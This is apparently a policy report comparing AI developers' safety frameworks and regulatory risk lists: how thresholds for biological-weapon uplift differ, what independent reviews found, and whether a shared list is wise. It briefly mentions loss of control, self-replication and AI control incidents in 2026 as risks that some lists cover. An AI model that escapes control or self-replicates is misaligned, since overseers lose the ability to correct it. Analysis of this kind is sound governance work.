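Biological weapons are the risk on which the lists agree most, yet METR's extracts from December 2025 show a range of thresholds.

| Developer | Who gets help | What they can make |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Microsoft, "High" | Someone of medium skill, such as a science graduate | A known CBRN threat |
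| Microsoft, "Critical" | Someone of low skill | A known CBRN threat |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | A biological weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | A viable pandemic agent |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Known medium-impact weapons |

Suppose Microsoft and OpenAI each had a model that could guide people with little scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Microsoft would probably rate its model "Critical", while OpenAI might rate its own only "High", because OpenAI reserves "Critical" for more extreme abilities. A customer comparing the labels might conclude that Microsoft's model was more dangerous, even if the two were identical.

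Magic's threshold requires a more difficult weapon, since a pandemic agent is much harder to make than many known toxins. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without reaching Magic's. The shared name shows that both companies consider the same subject dangerous, and a regulator can use it to decide which tests to request, but the companies might not stop at the same point.

#### What the independent comparisons found

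In a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The standards included ISO 31000, which is general, ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, and ISO 14971 for medical devices. For each step in the standards, from identifying a risk to treating it, the researchers looked for an equivalent in the frameworks.

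They found that the frameworks increasingly share a structure. All five set thresholds for particular risks, test for those risks, and link the results to safeguards. But the companies define thresholds for the same risk differently, seldom explain why they chose them, and rarely link them to how likely or severe the harm would be. The researchers could not tell whether the tiers within one framework represented equal levels of risk. For example, a "High" rating for cyberattacks might mean much more danger than a "High" rating for biology.

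The aviation industry has a common threshold that limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers with different aircraft can all work to that figure. Most AI thresholds describe a dangerous ability but give no probability. The state laws specify the size of the harm, but require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". One developer might therefore tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that killed 50 people, while another tolerated only one in a million.

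The researchers compared only published documents and acknowledge that companies may record more internally. They chose well-established frameworks, so the results may not hold for smaller developers. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they read.

The Future of Life Institute used a different method and found a similar weakness. Four of the 37 indicators its reviewers graded concern safety frameworks, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. The institute advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tie them to levels of risk, and advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It also found that frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and did not make clear who could stop a release.

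If the AI Office enforces the Code's rule that tiers be measurable, developers may adopt more precise thresholds, but these could still differ greatly from one company to another.

### When one document relies on another

Some agreement exists because the people writing one list consulted another. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the EU's codes of practice must take account of international approaches. A recital to the Act lists the risks those approaches had identified by 2024, which include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and self-replication, as well as bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. But the Commission included only some of these in the Code as specified risks.

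NIST borrowed some of the headings in its footnote from the interim Safety Report, and METR built its sample framework from the Code and SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues observe that proposals such as the NIST Profile and the Code build indirectly on both risk standards and developers' frameworks, but often leave the relationship implicit. A reader may mistake a borrowed category for independent confirmation.

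Legal duties have led to the most direct borrowing between lists. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, followed the Code in listing manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Comparisons of compliance documents will therefore usually show more convergence than comparisons of voluntary ones. Both results can be accurate, because compliance documents show what regulators have persuaded companies to write down, while voluntary ones show what companies choose to track without being told. The voluntary framework is the better guide for a buyer who wants to know how a developer would behave if the law changed.

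### Whether a shared list would be a good thing

A shared list would save work and make companies easier to compare. A developer could test a model for biological risk once and give the results to California, New York and the EU. Regulators could see which company had the weakest safeguards, and a company would find it harder to drop a risk from its list just as its models became dangerous.

One proposal would also share the thresholds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper published in November, says AI lacks a common measure of danger like the hazard categories for nuclear facilities. It proposes that NIST work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The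 agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

The analogy has a precedent, since Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels. However, a laboratory can usually identify the pathogen it handles, while a developer may not know what a model can do until long after training. Six months also seems short for agreeing on tests that companies have spent three years developing separately. The plan's main strength is that it addresses thresholds, where the lists disagree most.

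The argument against a shared list is that everyone could miss the same danger. In 2024, NIST had no category for the kind of AI control incidents that occurred in 2026, but the Commission and some developers did, so at least part of the field had begun to prepare. Loss of control would have been missing from every list if everyone had adopted only NIST's twelve categories, as would leaked medical records if everyone had adopted only OpenAI's three tracked risks.

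A fixed list can also become outdated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument supports SB 53's approach, which requires companies to publish their thresholds but lets them choose those thresholds. The weakness of this approach is that a company can comply by publishing a very lenient threshold, and outsiders can criticise it only if they understand what it means.

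International risk standards could provide many of the benefits of a shared list without the rigidity. They describe how an organisation should look for risks, including new ones, and decide whether they are acceptable, but, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they do not specify a set of risks. Most frontier safety frameworks instead start from a fixed set and include little about how the company would find other risks. The Code combines the two approaches, with four compulsory risks and a screening process for the rest.

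That combination seems the best model for the other lists. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are dangerous enough, and appear on enough of the lists, to deserve shared definitions and tests. Beyond those, a hospital and a model developer face such different problems that identical lists would serve at least one of them badly. Governments that want more convergence would gain more from agreeing on how to measure the few risks that nearly every list already includes than from making every list the same length.
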